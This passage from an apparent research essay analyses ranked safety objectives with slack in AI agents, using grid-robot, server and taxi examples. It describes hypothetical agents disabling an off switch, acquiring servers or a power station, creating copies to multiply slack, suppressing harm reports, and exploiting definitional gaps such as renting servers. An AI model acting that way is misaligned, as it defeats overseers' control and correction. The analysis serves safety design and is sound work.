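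They tested the method on a robot that crosses a 15 by 15 grid. The penalty for each move is 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if pedestrians are near and 5 otherwise. After training, the robot faced five new arrangements of start, goal, puddles and pedestrians. The method significantly reduced side effects in results averaged over 100 trials.

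Suppose the robot's route crosses 20 squares, and three of them are puddles, one with pedestrians nearby. The robot can slow down at any puddle for an extra cost of 1. The table shows the effect of slack under each order of the objectives, assuming the robot cannot find a better route and does not randomise.

| Top objective | Slack | Travel cost | Splash penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0 | 20 | 20 |
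| Task | 1 | 21 | 10 |
| Task | 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Avoiding splashes | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Avoiding splashes | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| Avoiding splashes | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When the task is ranked first, a slack of 1 lets the robot slow down for the pedestrians, and a slack of 3 removes all splashing. But the same kind of slack makes the robot splash pedestrians again if avoiding splashes is ranked first.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. The planner solves the task once with all actions and once without the actions that cause side effects. The slack is the difference in value, which is 3 in the example. If the robot cannot finish the task without a side effect, the procedure returns an infinite slack. In that case, or if the calculated slack is more than the user will accept, the user decides how much performance to give up.

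Ranking the task above safety works best against careless damage. The agent avoids a harmful act only if doing so reduces task performance by no more than the slack, however severe the harm. Suppose disabling an off switch saves a robot 50 units of travel and its slack is 5. Leaving the switch alone would exceed the slack, so the robot has to disable it, whatever the penalty on the lower objective. The slack therefore cannot prevent the harmful acts that help the task most. If safety is ranked first instead, the agent avoids any act whose harm exceeds the slack, however useful the act is.

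Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, limit their method to effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Their example is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. If going around the rug takes ten times as long, the user may prefer some dirt. They also suggest that a person could make small changes to the environment. Moving the rug, for example, would remove the conflict without any slack.

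### Resource-seeking under a strict ranking

A strict ranking with safety on top can encourage an agent to acquire resources. If more computers, sensors or money would make the top objective slightly more secure, the agent has to pursue them, even if this does great harm to the lower-ranked objectives.

The safety axiom used by Shakerinava and colleagues requires an agent to accept any loss of reward for even a slight reduction in the risk of an unsafe outcome. In their example, some moves carry a 10% risk of such an outcome, and the best policy gives up a high reward to reduce the total risk. A designer wants this when the safer policy merely earns less reward. But the axiom would also require the agent to take over a power station to reduce the risk by one in a billion, unless the top objective also counted the takeover as unsafe.

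The effect of a strict ranking depends largely on how the designer words the top objective. Shakerinava and colleagues mention Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Somebody is always at some risk, so a robot with this top objective could almost always do a little more to help, and its lower objectives might never affect what it does. If the top objective covers only harm that the agent causes itself, the safest policy may be to do nothing, just as a self-driving car can avoid causing accidents by staying parked. A strict ranking therefore leads to resource-seeking only when more resources keep improving performance on the top objective.

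Slack can reduce an agent's incentive to acquire more resources. Suppose an agent runs a safety system with a 1% chance of failure, a failure scores −100, and each extra server, up to 20, halves the chance. Under a strict ranking, the agent takes all 20, even if its second objective is to use as few as possible. With four, the expected loss is about 0.06, so a slack of 0.1 lets the agent stop there.

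Slack no longer reduces the number of servers the agent acquires if the second objective also benefits from them. Suppose the second objective is to maximise output, and each server adds to output. The slack permits any number from 4 to 20, so the agent takes 20. It no longer needs the extra servers for the top objective, safety, but it acquires them to increase output. More slack on safety does not help, because it gives the agent no reason to stop adding servers.

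The designer could rank low server use between safety and output. The agent would then stop at four servers, the only optimal number on the second objective. But with a slack of two servers on that objective, the agent can again choose based on output, so it takes six. If the agent makes a new choice every day and the planner measures slack from the number of servers the agent already has, that number can keep rising.

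Adding an objective of restraint thus works best when it ranks above every objective that rewards acquisition and has little or no slack.

### What the remedies require a designer to know

A designer who ranks safety first can try to prevent small risks from accumulating by applying the slack once to the whole policy. With a slack of 0.1, no discounting and a single possible harm of 100, the chance of harm over the run can then exceed the lowest attainable chance by at most 0.1 percentage points. The designer needs a good estimate of that lowest chance and must know how long the run lasts. If the agent restarts every day with a fresh slack, it may take a 0.1% risk each day, and after 1,000 days the chance of harm is again 63%.

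Copies raise the same difficulty. Nayebi allows the agent to create other agents and requires each to inherit its scores and weights unchanged. This preserves a strict priority but does not limit the total slack. If 1,000 copies inherit a slack of 0.1 each, together they can run the 63% risk that this slack forbids to a single agent. The agent could even have an instrumental reason to create copies, because each one adds slack. The designer would have to make all the copies share one allowance, which requires knowing how many exist and what each has done.

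An agent that records how much slack it has used, as the budgeted agents of Carrara and colleagues do, can't use the same allowance twice. But it may need to keep receiving rewards after training to maintain that record, and many agents don't. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) examines agents whose choices depend on the rewards they have already received. In its example, an agent receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and can then choose between the same two rewards. If the agent needs some reward on both objectives, it has to know which reward it received first.

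A record of actual harms would also limit the agent too late. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk 1,000 times has a 37% chance of causing no harm, in which case the record stays at zero. If the harm does occur, the first entry is 100, a thousand times a slack of 0.1. The record should therefore count expected harm, which the agent can do without further rewards if its risk estimates are accurate. But estimating a 0.1% risk with a standard error of half that size takes about 4,000 trials. If the agent estimates the risk at 0.01% instead, it can take ten times as many risks as the designer intended while its record stays within the budget.

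An agent whose remaining slack depends on reported harm may also gain from suppressing the reports. Nayebi's proof that a single ordinary reward cannot guarantee corrigibility uses a similar action, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a high constant. The ranking prevents suppression only if suppressing a report itself reduces a higher-ranked objective by more than the slack allows.

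Another remedy is to set the slack below the loss in safety score from every act the designer fears. This works in the example with the doors, where leaving them open lowers the score by exactly 1, so any smaller slack keeps them closed. In general, the designer has to know the loss from the mildest version of each act, including one small step of a gradual takeover. Errors in the safety estimates must also stay below a quarter of that loss, or no slack can reliably distinguish the step from noise. If a step lowers the score by 0.001, the errors must stay below 0.00025, on an objective where a single harm counts for 100.

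A designer can make this easier by penalising the act itself instead of its expected consequences. Under Nayebi's deference score, for example, acting without approval always scores 2 points less than waiting, however unlikely the act is to do harm, so a slack of 1 on that score would never permit it. For the chess agent, a penalty of 1 for each unauthorised server would block even the first takeover if the slack were below 1.

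The designer then no longer has to estimate the risk of each takeover, but does need a definition that covers every way of gaining control of a server. The penalty does not apply if the agent persuades a person to run its calculations, or rents a server through an account that the definition doesn't cover. Alcaraz's taxi used such a gap when it delayed a pickup until evening so that it could speed without breaking a rule.
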